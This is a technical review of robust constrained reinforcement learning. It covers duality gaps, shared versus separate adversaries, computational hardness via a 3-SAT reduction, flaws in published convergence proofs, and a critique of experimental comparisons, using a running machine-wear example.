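Zhang and colleagues allow mixed policies and prove that strong duality holds. Ma and colleagues consider a different set of policies, so the two results need not conflict.

They score a mixed policy by averaging the robust values of its members, so its robust return and robust cost are linear in the weights by definition, whatever the uncertainty set looks like. The problem becomes convex, and Slater's condition gives strong duality. (Their printed Lagrangian has a minus sign where a constraint of the form "at least τ" needs a plus.)

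On the machine, the best mixed policy is the 55:45 lottery from the training example, which has a robust cost of 1.9 and a robust return of 1.755. Allowing mixed policies therefore closes the gap by raising the primal value from 1.727 to the separate dual value of 1.755. The dual value doesn't change, because at any fixed λ an average of Lagrangians can't exceed the largest of them.

Mixing doesn't close the shared gap. The primal value rises to 1.755 here as well, but the dual value is still 1.9, which leaves a gap of 8/55 ≈ 0.145. Mixing makes the Lagrangian linear in the policy's weights, but the minimax theorem also requires it to be convex in λ, and the shared Lagrangian is still concave in λ.

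This would affect the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, which stops when the highest Lagrangian any policy can achieve at the average multiplier is close enough to the lowest Lagrangian of the current mixture over all multipliers. With separate adversaries, the difference between these two values shrinks towards zero. With a shared adversary on the machine, the first value would never fall below 1.9 and the second would never exceed 1.755, so the algorithm would never stop if the tolerance were below 0.145.

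Averaging each policy's own worst case assumes that the adversary sees which policy was drawn before it picks a model. The earlier robot must go left or right without knowing which way costs 1 and which costs 0. Each fixed choice has a robust cost of 1, so by this definition a coin toss between them does too. An adversary that had to commit before the toss could cause an expected cost of only 0.5. If the unknown is a fixed physical fact, such as which corridor is blocked, the definition is too conservative. It makes more sense if the environment can react to the robot.

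Strong duality doesn't depend on this assumption. If the adversary commits first, the robust return is a minimum of functions that are linear in the weights, so it is concave. The robust cost is a maximum of such functions, so it is convex. The problem is therefore still convex, and there is no duality gap under Slater's condition. The timing does affect the value of a lottery, though not on the machine, where all policies have the same two worst models.

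Ma and colleagues object that mixing redefines the problem instead of solving the classical one, which seems fair. Under the 55:45 lottery, the machine never tries to rest in 55% of episodes, and its expected wear in those episodes is 2 in every model, so the owner can promise only that the average over draws meets the budget. This may be fine for someone who owns a thousand machines and has a budget for the whole fleet. Someone with one machine and one draw has a 55% chance of getting a policy that exceeds the budget whatever q is.

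In a known model nobody needs to make this trade, because every lottery has a stationary policy with the same return and cost.

### A multiplier for every model

The claim "the constraint holds for every plausible model" is really a list of constraints, one for each P in U. Textbook duality gives every constraint its own multiplier, but the Lagrangian adversary uses a single λ for the whole list. Suppose we let the multiplier vary with the model, and still fix the whole schedule λ(P) before choosing the policy:

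min over λ(·) ≥ 0 of max over π of min over P in U of [ J_r(π,P) − λ(P) ( J_c(π,P) − b ) ]

This bound can't be worse than the shared dual, because λ(P) can be the same for all P. It also can't fall below the primal value, because a policy that stays within budget in every model always scores at least its robust return.

In the machine example, λ(P) can be set to a large number B at q = 0.25 and to zero everywhere else. The adversary can then choose q = 0.75, where wear carries no penalty and the score equals the low earnings, or q = 0.25, where any excess wear is penalized heavily. A single adversary can therefore test the return under one model and the budget under another, as two separate adversaries would.

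The bound is 1.765 with B = 10 and 1.731 with B = 100, and it approaches 19/11 ≈ 1.727 as B grows. The gap disappears in the limit without a lottery. The bound also falls below the separate dual value of 1.755, which stays higher because the separate Lagrangian gives x = 1 credit for its unspent budget. Here the credit exists only at q = 0.25, so the adversary avoids it by moving to q = 0.75.

The drawback is that the Lagrangian needs a multiplier λ(P) for every model P in U, usually infinitely many, and the reward r − λ(P)c changes with the model.

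A related approach treats the multiplier as the uncertain quantity. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study policies that must do well for every utility function in a set, with known transitions. They show that a constrained problem fits this form if the adversary picks the multipliers from a bounded convex set that contains an optimal one. They call the two problems equivalent, but without further conditions only their optimal values are guaranteed to match. On the machine with q = 0.5, the optimal multiplier is 1. If the set contains only 1, every policy scores 1.9, including those that break the budget. Extending the set to a range from 0 to any number above 1 makes only the right policy optimal.

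With uncertain transitions, even the value can be wrong. If the adversaries are separate and λ ranges from 0 to 27/11, which includes the optimal multiplier of the dual problem, the policy x = 0 scores 1.755 and the best safe policy scores 1.727. The safe policy scores higher only once the range extends past 30/11, as with the capped penalty earlier. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal multiplier is at most 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), where ζ is the slack in Slater's condition. This bound is about 32.7 for the machine, so letting λ range up to it is more than enough with separate adversaries.

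## Which formulation can be solved efficiently?

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a polynomial in its size. Whether robust constrained MDPs are tractable depends on the task. Checking whether a given policy stays within the budget is tractable for the usual uncertainty sets, with either kind of adversary. Finding the best policy for a fixed multiplier λ is tractable with a shared Lagrangian adversary but can be very hard with separate ones. Finding the best policy that stays within the budget in every model is hard in general, even with a shared adversary.

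### Checking a given policy

To check a policy, the owner of the machine computes its robust cost and compares it with the budget. With several constraints, this takes one robust evaluation per constraint, plus one for the return. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, the owner can do each evaluation by repeated substitution in the robust Bellman equation. With γ = 0.5, 11 rounds reduce an error of 2 to below 0.001. With γ = 0.99, reducing an error of 100 to the same level takes about 1,150 rounds, which is still manageable.

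Kitamura and colleagues list the common uncertainty sets that have efficient evaluation methods, including norm balls and Kullback–Leibler sets. Evaluation is also easy for finite sets, rectangular or not, because one can evaluate the policy in each model in turn.

Evaluation is NP-hard for general convex sets, and *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) cites a proof that this holds even for convex polyhedra. For r-rectangular sets, evaluation is tractable only if rewards don't depend on the next state. Grand-Clément proves that it is otherwise NP-hard even with r = 1, although the papers that introduced these sets claimed it was tractable.

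A shared adversary saves little work here, because the owner needs the robust cost anyway.

### A fixed multiplier with one adversary

Once λ is fixed, the Lagrangian adversary faces a single payoff, r − λc, and no constraint is left. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the best policy solves

w(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ · min over P_sa of Σ_s′ P_sa(s′) w(s′) }

where P_sa ranges over the allowed next-state distributions for that state and action. This is robust dynamic programming with a modified reward, and it runs in polynomial time. Several constraints only change the reward, to r minus the sum of λ_j c_j.

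For the machine with b = 1.9 and λ = 2.8, each step of running pays 1 − 2.8 = −1.8. Starting from zero, the estimates for a running machine are −1.8, −2.475 and −2.841, and they converge to −3.2. Adding the constant λb = 5.32 gives a Lagrangian of 2.12, and the best policy is always to try to rest.

The owner still doesn't have the best safe policy, x = 8/19. The solution jumps from x = 0 to x = 1 at λ = 1, so no multiplier makes x = 8/19 the only solution. x = 1 is safe, but it guarantees earnings of only 1.455, compared with 1.727 for x = 8/19.

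### A fixed multiplier with two adversaries

With separate adversaries, the Lagrangian contains the sum of two robust values. As Wang and colleagues pointed out, such a sum is generally not the robust value of any single reward, so the equation for w(s) no longer applies.

One might try greedy iteration anyway. This means computing the robust return and robust cost of the current policy, choosing in each state the action with the best combination of the two, and repeating until nothing changes. In an ordinary MDP, and in a robust one with an (s,a)-rectangular set, this ends at the best policy. On the machine with λ = 2.8, it can end in two places:

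| Current policy | Earnings lost by one attempt to rest | Wear saved | Net gain at λ = 2.8 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.025 | Keep running |
| x = 1 | 0.273 | 0.111 | +0.038 | Keep trying to rest |

An owner who starts from x = 0 stays there, where the Lagrangian is 1.72, although the Lagrangian at x = 1 is 1.797. The owner gets stuck at x = 0 in this way for every λ between 27/11 and 3. With the Lagrangian adversary and the same λ, one greedy step takes the owner from x = 0 to x = 1.

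Policy gradient methods, which change the policy in small steps, each in the direction that improves the score fastest, have the same problem. At x = 0, the Lagrangian changes at a rate of −0.75 + 0.25λ as x rises. This rate is negative for λ below 3, so every small step towards resting lowers the score.

Kitamura and colleagues had already shown that such local optima can be far below the best value. In their example, U contains only two models. The policy that always takes the second action has its worst return in one model and its worst cost in the other. Shifting toward the first action improves the return in the one model but raises the cost in the other. The gradients of these two effects cancel, although switching completely to the first action would improve the Lagrangian. A slight change to the example makes this policy a strict local optimum. They prove that, for every discount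 factor γ, some problem has a strict local optimum at least 3γH/16 below the best value, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible return if rewards are at most 1 per step. This gap is 0.19 out of 2 for γ = 0.5 and 18.6 out of 100 for γ = 0.99.

For some budgets, the trap occurs at the optimal multiplier, so tuning λ better wouldn't avoid it. Traps can occur even when the uncertainty set is rectangular, as the machine's is.

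### An exception for contaminated models

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has to find the best policy for the current multiplier in every round. They found that greedy iteration is not a valid way to do this in general, even though mixed policies remove the duality gap. It does work for their R-contamination sets, in which the adversary picks the next state with probability β, provided the system also has a fail state.

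To see what each assumption does, write R(s) and C(s) for the policy's return and cost from state s in the nominal model, with the discount factor lowered to γ(1 − β). Solving the robust Bellman equation for a contaminated model gives

robust return from s = R(s) + γβ/(1 − γ) · min over s′ of R(s′)

robust cost from s = C(s) + γβ/(1 − γ) · max over s′ of C(s′)

The state with the lowest return can differ from the state with the highest cost, and both can change with the policy. So contamination alone doesn't reduce the problem to an ordinary MDP. If there is also a fail state, the last term in each line is the same for every policy, and the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc.

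Zhang and colleagues print the Lagrangian with a mistaken minus sign, and a greedy step using that sign would favour policies that violate the constraint more.

### Replacing the sum by a maximum

If adding the two quantities causes the conflict, one could try not to add them. Fix a target return y and minimise the larger of the return shortfall and the cost excess:

min over π of max over P in U of max{ y − J_r(π,P), J_c(π,P) − b }

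Here it makes no difference whether the adversaries are shared or separate. The order of two maxima can be swapped, so a single adversary that picks one model and then the larger quantity does exactly as much harm as two adversaries that each pick a model for their own quantity. The problem is still hard because the adversary now chooses a quantity as well as a model, and the quantity must be the same in every state. As Kitamura and colleagues note, this larger set of choices isn't rectangular even if U is, so robust dynamic programming doesn't apply.

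This maximum is the core of their epigraph method. With H = 100, finding the right y to within 0.01 takes only about 14 halvings of the range. For each y, an inner loop minimises the maximum by following the gradient of whichever quantity is currently larger.

The inner loop works on the machine example. With b = 1.9 and y = 19/11, the wear excess is larger than the earnings shortfall when x is below 8/19, and it falls as x rises. Above 8/19, the shortfall is larger and grows with x. Reducing the larger quantity by gradient descent therefore leads to x = 8/19 from either side, which is the policy that the Lagrangian methods could not single out.

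Kitamura and colleagues claimed that this always happens: the maximum has no bad local optima, so the method finds a near-optimal policy after roughly ε^(−4) robust evaluations, where ε is the permitted error. Their erratum withdraws the claim. At a policy where several models are equally bad, the proof considered the gradient in each of them and assumed that if none of these vanishes, no weighted average of them does either. But the average of −1 and 1 is 0. (They had presented the proof as correcting a crucial error in an earlier one, for robust MDPs without constraints.)

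The erratum refers to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and three others, 2026), which shows that the claim is false as well as unproved. Its counterexample has three states, two actions and two models that mirror each other, with no budget. The worst-case cost is 0.505 for the policy that always takes the second action and 0.1 for the policy that always takes the first. Starting from the second-action policy, a small change in either state lowers the cost in one model but raises it by more in the other, so the worst-case cost rises. Gradient steps of size η from this policy never move any action probability more than 3η from its initial value.

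The paper also gives two conditions under which gradient methods reach the best policy. One is that each policy has a unique worst transition model. The machine doesn't meet this condition, because at x = 8/19 the worst shortfall, at q = 0.75, equals the worst excess, at q = 0.25. The machine still has no trap, so the condition isn't necessary.

### Why finding a safe policy is hard

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* proves that no efficient algorithm can avoid all of these traps unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard with an (s,a)-rectangular set.

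The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", each with three variables, some of them negated. The question is whether one can assign true or false to every variable so that all the clauses hold. The proof turns a formula into a robust constrained MDP as follows:

1. From the initial state, the adversary chooses which clause comes next.
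2. In the clause's state, the policy chooses one of its three variables.
3. The system moves to that variable's state and stays there. At each step the policy answers "true" or "false".

Each clause has its own constraint, with a cost of 1/(2 − γ) per step in the clause's own state. In the state of any variable in the clause, the cost per step is 1/(2 − γ) if the policy gives the answer that satisfies the clause and 1 if it gives the other answer. All other costs are zero. The cost in the clause's own state ensures that the worst model for each constraint is the one that leads to its clause. All constraints share the budget γ/((2 − γ)(1 − γ)).

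With γ = 0.5, the two costs are 2/3 and 1, and the budget is 2/3. If the policy picks a variable and always gives the right answer for the clause, the discounted cost is 0.5 × 2/3 in the clause's state plus 0.5 × 2/3 afterwards, which equals the budget. If it gives the wrong answer at least half the time, the cost is at least 3/4.

If some assignment satisfies every clause, a policy meets every budget by answering according to that assignment and picking, in each clause, a variable that makes the clause true. If no assignment satisfies every clause, then for any policy, assigning each variable the policy's likelier answer leaves at least one clause false. The likelier answer is wrong for all three variables in that clause, so whichever one the policy picks, it answers wrongly at least half the time and exceeds the clause's budget by at least 1/12. An algorithm that reliably found policies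 within 1/12 of the budget, when they exist, would therefore solve 3-SAT.

The problem is hard because the policy must assign A the same value whichever clause led to it. Evaluating a policy isn't the source of the difficulty, since the worst model for each constraint is known in advance.

The construction also shows that with separate adversaries, finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the multipliers are fixed. If all rewards are zero and every multiplier is 1, the Lagrangian is minus the sum of the worst-case excesses, each tested on its own clause. None of these excesses can be negative, so the best Lagrangian is 0 if the formula can be satisfied and at most −1/12 if it can't. A shared adversary has to choose one model for all the constraints, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP, which dynamic programming solves in polynomial time.

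This advantage disappears if the adversary sets the multipliers λ after seeing the policy. With multipliers capped at B, this version of the shared formulation is the rectified penalty, and its best score on the same problem is 0 if the formula can be satisfied and at most −B/12 otherwise. So this version, which can guarantee safety, is NP-hard. The shared formulation can be solved efficiently when λ is fixed before the policy is chosen, but it then gives only the looser dual bound.

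### What the hardness proof leaves open

The proof needs as many constraints as the formula has clauses, so it doesn't cover problems with one constraint or any other fixed number. The erratum states the result without this qualification. This gap is important because most formulations in this field have one or a few constraints.

The proof also applies only to stationary policies. A policy that kept track of which clause it came from could act differently for each clause, and so meet every budget even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Memory makes these particular problems trivial, but finding good policies with memory may still be hard in general.

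Finally, the proof rules out efficient methods only if their error must be below γ²/(2(2 − γ)). For γ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.49, while total costs can be as high as 100. The proof leaves open whether an efficient method could always come within, say, 5 of the budget.

### Testing the positive results

Several papers claim convergence guarantees for robust constrained MDPs. Unless P = NP, any such guarantee that covers problems with many constraints must either rely on an assumption that excludes the hard ones or be wrong.

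The strongest promise comes from Ganguly and colleagues in their work on iteration complexity. They use the maximum without a target return, which avoids the outer search. In the common notation, they minimise

max{ (H − robust return)/K, robust cost − b }

for a large constant K. With K = 2H/ε, the solution exceeds the budget by at most ε. For the machine with ε = 0.1, this means K = 40, and the solution is x ≈ 0.393 with wear only 0.006 over budget. They report that a gradient method finds a policy that is within budget and at most ε from the best return in O(ξ^(−2) ε^(−2)) iterations, where ξ is a known slack. Without a known slack, they report O(ε^(−4)) iterations and a violation of at most ε.

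The faster rate requires the *optimal* policy to have slack ξ, which is a restrictive condition. If the best safe policy is strictly within budget, small changes to it are also safe, so none of them can improve the robust return. The policy is therefore a local optimum of the problem without a budget. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* confirms that every such local optimum is global, provided every state has a positive starting probability. In that case, the budget doesn't lower the best achievable robust return. The machine with b = 1.9 doesn't meet the slack condition, because its best safe policy uses the whole budget.

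Even this strong condition doesn't exclude the hard problems. Raising every budget in the 3-SAT construction with γ = 0.5 by 1/24, half of the 1/12, gives some policy a slack of 1/24 if the formula can be satisfied, and that policy is optimal because all rewards are zero. If the formula can't be satisfied, every policy still exceeds some budget by at least 1/24. The adversary's choice of clause also fits the Kullback–Leibler sets that Ganguly and colleagues focus on. With M clauses, a radius of ln M around a uniform nominal choice allows any clause, and the other transitions can't change because they are certain. Running the algorithm and checking its output would then solve 3-SAT.

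Ganguly and colleagues say their bound depends less on the number of states and on H than Kitamura and colleagues' bound, which is polynomial in both. Unless P = NP, a polynomial bound can't hold for all problems with many constraints. The result might still hold for a single constraint, but that would need a separate proof.

Bossens and Nitanda report an error of order T^(−1/3) after T samples, averaged over their algorithm's policies. They assume bounded multipliers and a policy that satisfies the constraints with slack in every model. They also assume a small uncertainty set, whose radius for the usual norms must be of order (1 − γ)²/(A√S), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With γ = 0.99, 100 states and four actions, the radius is about 0.0000025, up to a constant factor. This condition keeps one term of the error bound from growing with the size of the problem. The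 theorem doesn't cover the 3-SAT construction, because the adversary there has complete freedom at the initial state.

However, the proof has its own gap, which concerns the shared adversary. The algorithm records costs in the models that its adversary selects, but the theorem is about the worst case. The proof connects the two with a lemma stating that a policy's value in one model is at most a fixed positive multiple of its value in any other. This is true if costs are never negative, but Bossens and Nitanda write the constraint as "value at most zero", so a policy with slack must have a negative value. For the machine with x = 0.4 and b = 1.9, the excess is −0.161 at q = 0.75 and +0.005 at q = 0.25, and no positive multiple of −0.161 is as large as 0.005. The proof that the multipliers stay bounded also uses the lemma, and the other parts of the theorem rely on that bound. The rate may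 still be correct, but the published argument doesn't establish it.

The guarantee of Ma and colleagues is weaker but less open to this kind of objection. Their method improves the return while the policy is within budget and reduces the cost when it isn't. The error includes a term proportional to the diameter of U, and longer training doesn't remove it. If U is tiny, the problem is close to a constrained MDP with a known model, which is easy to solve. If U is as large as in the 3-SAT construction, the guarantee is not very informative, so the two results don't conflict.

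Other methods aren't guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy. According to the overview by Bossens and Nitanda, the method of Sun and colleagues guarantees feasibility and improvement, and that of Wang and colleagues reaches a stationary point, with an error of order T^(−1/4). A stationary point is a policy that no small change improves to first order, such as x = 0 on the machine with λ = 2.8.

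## What have experiments shown?

Because there are few firm guarantees, the choice between formulations rests partly on experiments. These suggest that a policy is better at staying within budget if the budget is checked during training on models chosen to raise cost. They provide little evidence on whether return and cost should share an adversary, because none of the papers discussed here tests both versions with the same algorithm and uncertainty set.

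### Robust return, robust cost or both

The earliest of these experiments, from 2020, is still the closest to a test of separate adversaries. Mankowitz and colleagues trained simulated robots on six tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart or walking on two legs. Each task varied one physical property, such as the mass of the pole or the length of the robot's thigh. The uncertainty set contained three values of that property, and the tests used nine or ten others. The cost was roughly the share of time steps in which the robot broke a safety condition, such as a limit on joint speed.

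The experiments compared four versions to show what each kind of robustness contributes. R3C uses separate worst cases, RC makes only the constraint robust, a third version makes only the return robust and applies the budget in the nominal model, and a fourth is not robust. The table gives the average return (out of 1,000) and the average excess over budget for two standard learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO.

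| Robust to the worst case for | D4PG: return | D4PG: excess | DMPO: return | DMPO: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only (RC) | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both, separately (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making the return robust hardly changed the excess. Making the cost robust cut it by more than a third and didn't lower the return in these tests. The differences in return are less certain, because the reported spreads of the averages range from 57 to 93.

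In one of the walker tasks, whether the policy met the budget on a test model depended on which model was used to apply the budget in training. When training used the nominal model, the policy soon met the budget and the multiplier fell to zero, but the policy then exceeded the budget on the test model. When training used the worst of the three models, the multiplier stayed positive and the policy met the budget both in training and on the test model. Its cost ended up well below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues take as a sign that robust training can be too conservative.

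Even R3C exceeded the budget by 0.10 on average, which is a lot when the budget is 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover most of the tests, so this doesn't refute it. Only 16 of the 55 test values lie within the range used in training. The walker's torso, for example, is at most 0.34 long in training but at least 0.42 in the tests. So the experiment mostly measures how well policies work on models outside U.

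### Three ways to choose a shared model

In 2023, Bossens compared shared adversaries using five versions of the algorithm by Russel and colleagues. Three differed only in whether the adversary minimised the return, maximised the cost or minimised the Lagrangian. A fourth trained the Lagrangian adversary gradually, and the fifth used the nominal model.

In the first task, the agent managed an inventory and could exceed a limit on order size by about one item every ten steps. In the other two, it had to cross a five-by-five grid while avoiding costly cells. In each task, a random policy collected data, from which Bossens estimated a nominal model and a 90% confidence set around it. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. The tests then changed the demand for stock, the chance that a move succeeds, or the direction of some moves.

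The score is a penalised return, the return minus 500 times the excess over budget:

| Test | Reward-worst | Cost-worst | Lagrangian | Lagrangian, gradual | Nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,843 | −7,812 | 32 | −3,059 | −3,977 |
| Grid 1, moves fail | −4,826 | −200 | −191 | −77 | −134 |
| Grid 1, moves redirected | −4,751 | −735 | −274 | −72 | −124 |
| Grid 2, moves fail | −276 | −31 | −317 | −48 | −259 |
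| Grid 2, failed moves go to the worst cell | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,451 | −1,437 | −1,682 |

Training against the reward-worst adversary never did best, and in four of the five tests it did worse than nominal training, which ignores the uncertainty. That fits the machine example, where the reward-worst test was also less safe than planning for q = 0.5. But the results are noisy. The score of −4,826 has a spread of 4,538, so a few very bad runs may account for much of it, and on Grid 2 the differences from nominal training are well within the noise.

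No choice of adversary did best in every test. The cost-worst adversary did best on Grid 2, where Bossens says avoiding costly cells is harder than eventually finding the goal. On Grid 1, training against it produced a safe but useless policy in the first test, with a score of exactly −200 and no spread. A policy would get that score if it lost 1 per step for the maximum 200 steps and never entered a costly cell or reached the goal.

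The inventory result is harder to explain. A policy that meets its budget in the cost-worst model should meet it in every other model in the set, yet cost-worst training gave the lowest score of the five. Unless profits or losses were very large, that score of −7,812 implies an excess of about 16 items, compared with a budget of only about 9.5 for a whole undiscounted episode. Either the tests used models outside the set, or training didn't find a policy that meets the budget in the cost-worst model. Bossens reports that training oscillated in this task and attributes this to abrupt changes in the estimated worst model.

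Changing how the adversary learns affected scores about as much as changing its aim. Gradual training improved the Lagrangian adversary's score from −191 to −77 in the first test on Grid 1, but lowered it from 32 to −3,059 in the inventory task.

Some of the tests were certainly outside the uncertainty set, so no formulation's guarantees apply to them. For Grid 2, moves always succeeded during data collection, and the set allowed changes of at most 0.085 in total probability, so a move could fail at most about 4% of the time. In the last test, moves failed half the time. If each step again costs 1, even the best policy there exceeded the budget, which was about 0.63 for an undiscounted episode, by more than 2.

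### The Lagrangian adversary against nominal training

In 2025, Bossens and Nitanda tested their method on balancing a pole on a cart and on managing an inventory of one or three items. The cart's average speed had to stay below a limit, and the inventory tasks limited how the agent could trade. The adversary could change a few physical or demand parameters within fixed ranges. They compared robust and non-robust versions of their main algorithm, which isolates the effect of adding a Lagrangian adversary.

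It also had two rules for the multiplier. One clips it to a fixed range, and the "augmented" rule also adds a multiple of the current constraint cost when updating the policy. The table gives the mean and lowest penalised returns over all test models after the longer of two training periods.

| Task and multiplier rule | Nominal: mean | Nominal: lowest | Adversary: mean | Adversary: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
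| Cart and pole, clipped | 36.0 | −42.4 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| Cart and pole, augmented | 35.1 | −56.3 | 38.6 | 5.0 |
| One item, clipped | −838 | −939 | −838 | −939 |
| One item, augmented | −838 | −939 | −838 | −939 |
| Three items, clipped | −1,139 | −5,469 | −2,198 | −5,526 |
| Three items, augmented | −1,146 | −4,664 | −928 | −3,118 |

On the cart, the adversary worked as intended, making the worst test result much less bad while lowering the mean return slightly, from 44.5 to 41.6 with the clipped rule. But a different, more cautious algorithm without an adversary had a lowest score of 21.6, well above those of both robust versions in the table. Adding an adversary to that algorithm raised that score only to 21.9. An algorithm that gets a lower return and stays well away from the limit may gain little from robust training.

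With one item, the adversary made no difference. Bossens and Nitanda suggest this is because the nominal model overlaps a lot with the others in the set. Comparing safety on this task is also difficult because every constrained policy went over budget in almost every test. If no policy can meet the budget, the task can't show which formulation is better at meeting it.

With three items, the adversary's effect depended on the multiplier rule. The adversary nearly doubled the average loss under the clipped rule but improved both the mean and the lowest score under the augmented rule.

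### Separate worst cases without a multiplier

Ma and colleagues evaluate their method on a four-by-six grid and on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They compare it only with CRPO, the non-robust algorithm it extends. In the grid, a short path to the target passes close to obstacles and a longer one avoids them. The agent trains on a model in which every move succeeds, with an uncertainty set around that model, and the test adds a chance of slipping. The discounted cost of hitting obstacles or leaving the grid must stay below 0.2.

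The robust method learned the longer path and CRPO learned the short one. This clearly illustrates why robustness matters, but it doesn't show whether the second adversary helped. A shared adversary might have found the longer path too, because slipping into an obstacle both lowers the reward and raises the cost. Robustness also isn't the only difference between the two methods, since only the robust one keeps track of the best return found so far.

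Slipping is also just one kind of disturbance. Ma and colleagues treat it as effectively a worst case, but they don't choose it by maximising the cost of the policy under test. The same caveat applies to the CartPole result of Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh.

### What a penalised return rewards

Most of these comparisons rely on a penalised return, which takes return and cost from the same test model, as in a real deployment. The lowest value of this score over a set of models is exactly the objective of the rectified penalty, which has a shared adversary, so comparing methods by their lowest score measures how well each one solves the shared problem. Bossens sets the penalty weight to 500 because that is the largest multiplier allowed in training. The mean score differs because good results in some models can offset violations in others.

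In the machine example, this can favour an unsafe policy. Suppose the owner tests two policies on 11 machines, with q ranging from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. The budget is 1.9 and the penalty weight is 10.

| | x = 8/19 ≈ 0.421 | x = 20/57 ≈ 0.351 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean penalised return | 1.811 | 1.825 |
| Lowest penalised return | 1.727 | 1.756 |
| Largest excess over budget | 0 | 0.016 |

The second policy does better on both scores, although it breaks the budget at q = 0.25. The first is the best policy that keeps to the budget on every machine, but it scores lower because keeping to the budget reduces its earnings. Raising the weight to 20 ranks the first policy above the second on both scores. But for any finite weight, some policy that slightly breaks the budget still beats x = 8/19 on lowest score, for the same reason that no finite cap on the multiplier was enough.

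Bossens and Nitanda also report a signed version, which adds credit for staying under budget. They argue that a policy with budget to spare is more likely to be safe in a worst model that the tests missed. That is reasonable with one constraint, but with several, slack in one can hide a violation of another. In the three-item task, the non-robust augmented algorithm has the best signed score, and it looks comfortably safe by that measure because its score is at least 1,556 in every test model. Yet in one of those models its ordinary penalised return is −4,664.

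For the claim "the constraint holds for every plausible model", the relevant number is the largest excess over all models in U, without any return added to it. None of these papers tabulates it:

| Experiment | Test models | Reported evidence on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Mankowitz and colleagues | 9 or 10 per task | Excess averaged over all tests and tasks |
| Bossens | 9 demand patterns; several levels of disturbance on the grids | Mean penalised return, and plots of the excess at each setting |
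| Bossens and Nitanda | 176 for the cart, 44 for one item, 704 for three items | Mean and lowest penalised return, and plots of the cost at each level of distortion |
| Ma and colleagues | A grid with slippery moves, and Mountain Car | Comparison with CRPO |

### Could the tests miss the cost-worst model?

If the owner leaves out only the machine with q = 0.25, the policy x = 20/57 passes all ten remaining tests. Its wear is exactly 1.9 at q = 0.30 and lower on the other nine machines.

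Bossens and Nitanda use far more test models than the others, but they warn that these may not include the worst one. They test 11 levels of distortion, with 16, 4 or 64 variants at each level, depending on the task. The tasks have four, two and six uncertain parameters respectively, so these numbers match the corners of a box with one dimension per parameter. If the variants are corners, all the tests lie on the diagonals of the box and would miss a cost that peaks when one parameter is extreme and another is close to its nominal value. A bad corner could also go unnoticed in the plots, which show the average over the variants at each level.

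Small tasks, such as the 25-cell, four-action grids in Bossens, do not require sampling, because the robust Bellman equation gives the worst-case model for cost. For each state and action, it requires the same minimisation that the training algorithm already performs, but with a different payoff.

In larger tasks, an experimenter could train a new adversary against the finished policy solely to raise one constraint's cost. If the adversary finds a violation, the policy is unsafe. Finding none is stronger evidence of safety than passing a fixed grid of tests, but it isn't proof, because the search may get stuck before reaching a violation.

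### A comparison that would isolate the adversary

Bossens holds the algorithm and the uncertainty set fixed but compares only shared adversaries. Mankowitz and colleagues also hold them fixed, but their alternatives to separate adversaries evaluate the return, the cost or both under the nominal model. Bossens and Nitanda criticise R3C without running it, and their scores can't be compared with those of Mankowitz and colleagues because even the cart-and-pole tasks have different goals and constraints.

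A direct test would train the same policy-learning algorithm with separate, reward-worst, cost-worst and Lagrangian adversaries on the same rectangular set. The tasks should be small enough to compute every robust return and robust cost exactly. It would also help to solve each formulation exactly, by exhaustive search if necessary. Otherwise, as in the inventory task, a poor result might come from training rather than the formulation.

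Each version needs its own tuning. On the machine, the multiplier settles near 1 with a Lagrangian adversary and near 2.45 with separate adversaries, so a starting value or cap chosen for one version can make the other perform worse. Separate adversaries also need more computation per update, so comparisons should report results at equal computation as well as at equal numbers of updates.

At least one task should have a single model that is worst for both return and cost, like the machine that breaks down and leaks oil. All the adversaries then choose the same model, so any difference in the results must come from the implementation. In another task, return and cost should rise together, as on the original machine, because the reward-worst test is expected to fail there.

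The main result would be the share of training runs whose final policy exceeds the budget in the model that maximizes its cost, and by how much. The experiment should also compare the return reported in training with the true robust return. Training with a shared adversary overstated the robust return on the machine.

Finally, the experimenter should repeat training with several budgets and plot robust return against robust cost for each formulation. A method that exceeds a budget of 1.9 might work well if it is trained with a budget of 1.8 instead. In the machine example, the plot couldn't separate the formulations, because every stationary policy is described by a single number x and all of them lie on one curve. A grid with a short, risky path and a long, safe one offers more ways to trade return against cost. If one formulation gives a higher robust return at every level of robust cost,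 it is the better choice on that task, and this comparison doesn't require choosing a penalty for violations.
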